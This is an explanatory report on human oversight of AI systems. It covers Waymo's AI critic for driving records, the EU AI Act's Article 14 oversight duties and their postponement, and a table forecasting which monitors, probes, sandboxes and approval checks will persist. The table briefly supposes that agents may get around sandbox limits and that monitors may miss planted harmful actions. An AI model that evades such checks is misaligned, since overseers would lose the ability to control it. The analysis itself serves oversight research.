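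People help decide whether a new version of Waymo's AI driver is ready for the road, but they don't approve each manoeuvre, which would be far too slow. An AI "Critic" searches driving records for bad behaviour so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. Waymo compares a driver without a good critic to one "grading its own homework". But the Critic and the driver are built on the same underlying model, so they may share some mistakes.

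### What European law requires

Laws can keep people involved even when competition would push them out. The AI Act's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
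- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

In remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. In general, oversight must suit the risks and the system's autonomy. Better performance could therefore justify lighter oversight, but it wouldn't remove the requirement for it.

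These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, as the table shows.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as biometric identification (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

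One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards that explain how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the others. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendment mostly bought time without fixing them.

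The law also leaves gaps. A system already on the market when the rules take effect has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent that writes code inside a software company would usually not count as high-risk. A developer can also provide a stop button and clear instructions without ensuring that the person in charge will notice a problem in time.

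### Forecasts for each kind of oversight

The forecasts below are inferences from the record, and they assume that developers keep building models in roughly the same way. A check "persists" if it continues to reduce harm or provide assurance, even if some companies don't use it.

| Mechanism | Forecast | Reason | Observation that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate call in which a model reviews its own work, without new information | Absorbed | Strong reasoning models gain little from checking their own answers | Strong models catch many more of their own harmful actions in a separate review than while working |
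| Reading the chain of thought | Persists, but for fewer tasks | Models can do more without writing out their steps | Models do day-long tasks without written reasoning, or training keeps the reasoning of the strongest models informative |
| Watching actions | Human reading replaced by a learned module | Agents produce more activity than people can read | Learned monitors miss many planted harmful actions that people catch |
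| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Persists | They can stop misuse when someone has tricked the model into helping | Expert attackers need just as long to defeat the model without classifiers |
| Probes | Persists, mostly under the developer's control | They cost little and don't need written reasoning | Probes stop detecting planted misbehaviour in new models |
| Permissions and sandboxes | Persists | They limit damage without anyone having to understand the model | Agents regularly get around well-configured limits, or long trials show no more harm without them |
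| Human approval of each action | Replaced by a learned module, except where the law or high stakes keep a person involved | Its relative cost grows as agents get faster | Reviewers catch many planted harmful requests that automatic monitors miss, at an acceptable cost |
| Outside audits | Persists | Their value comes from independence | Audit results no longer predict how models behave in use |
| Checks on a driverless car's planned path | Persists, with learned parts | The check is fast, and a single error can kill | Cars without a separate check match the safety record of cars with one over hundreds of millions of comparable miles |
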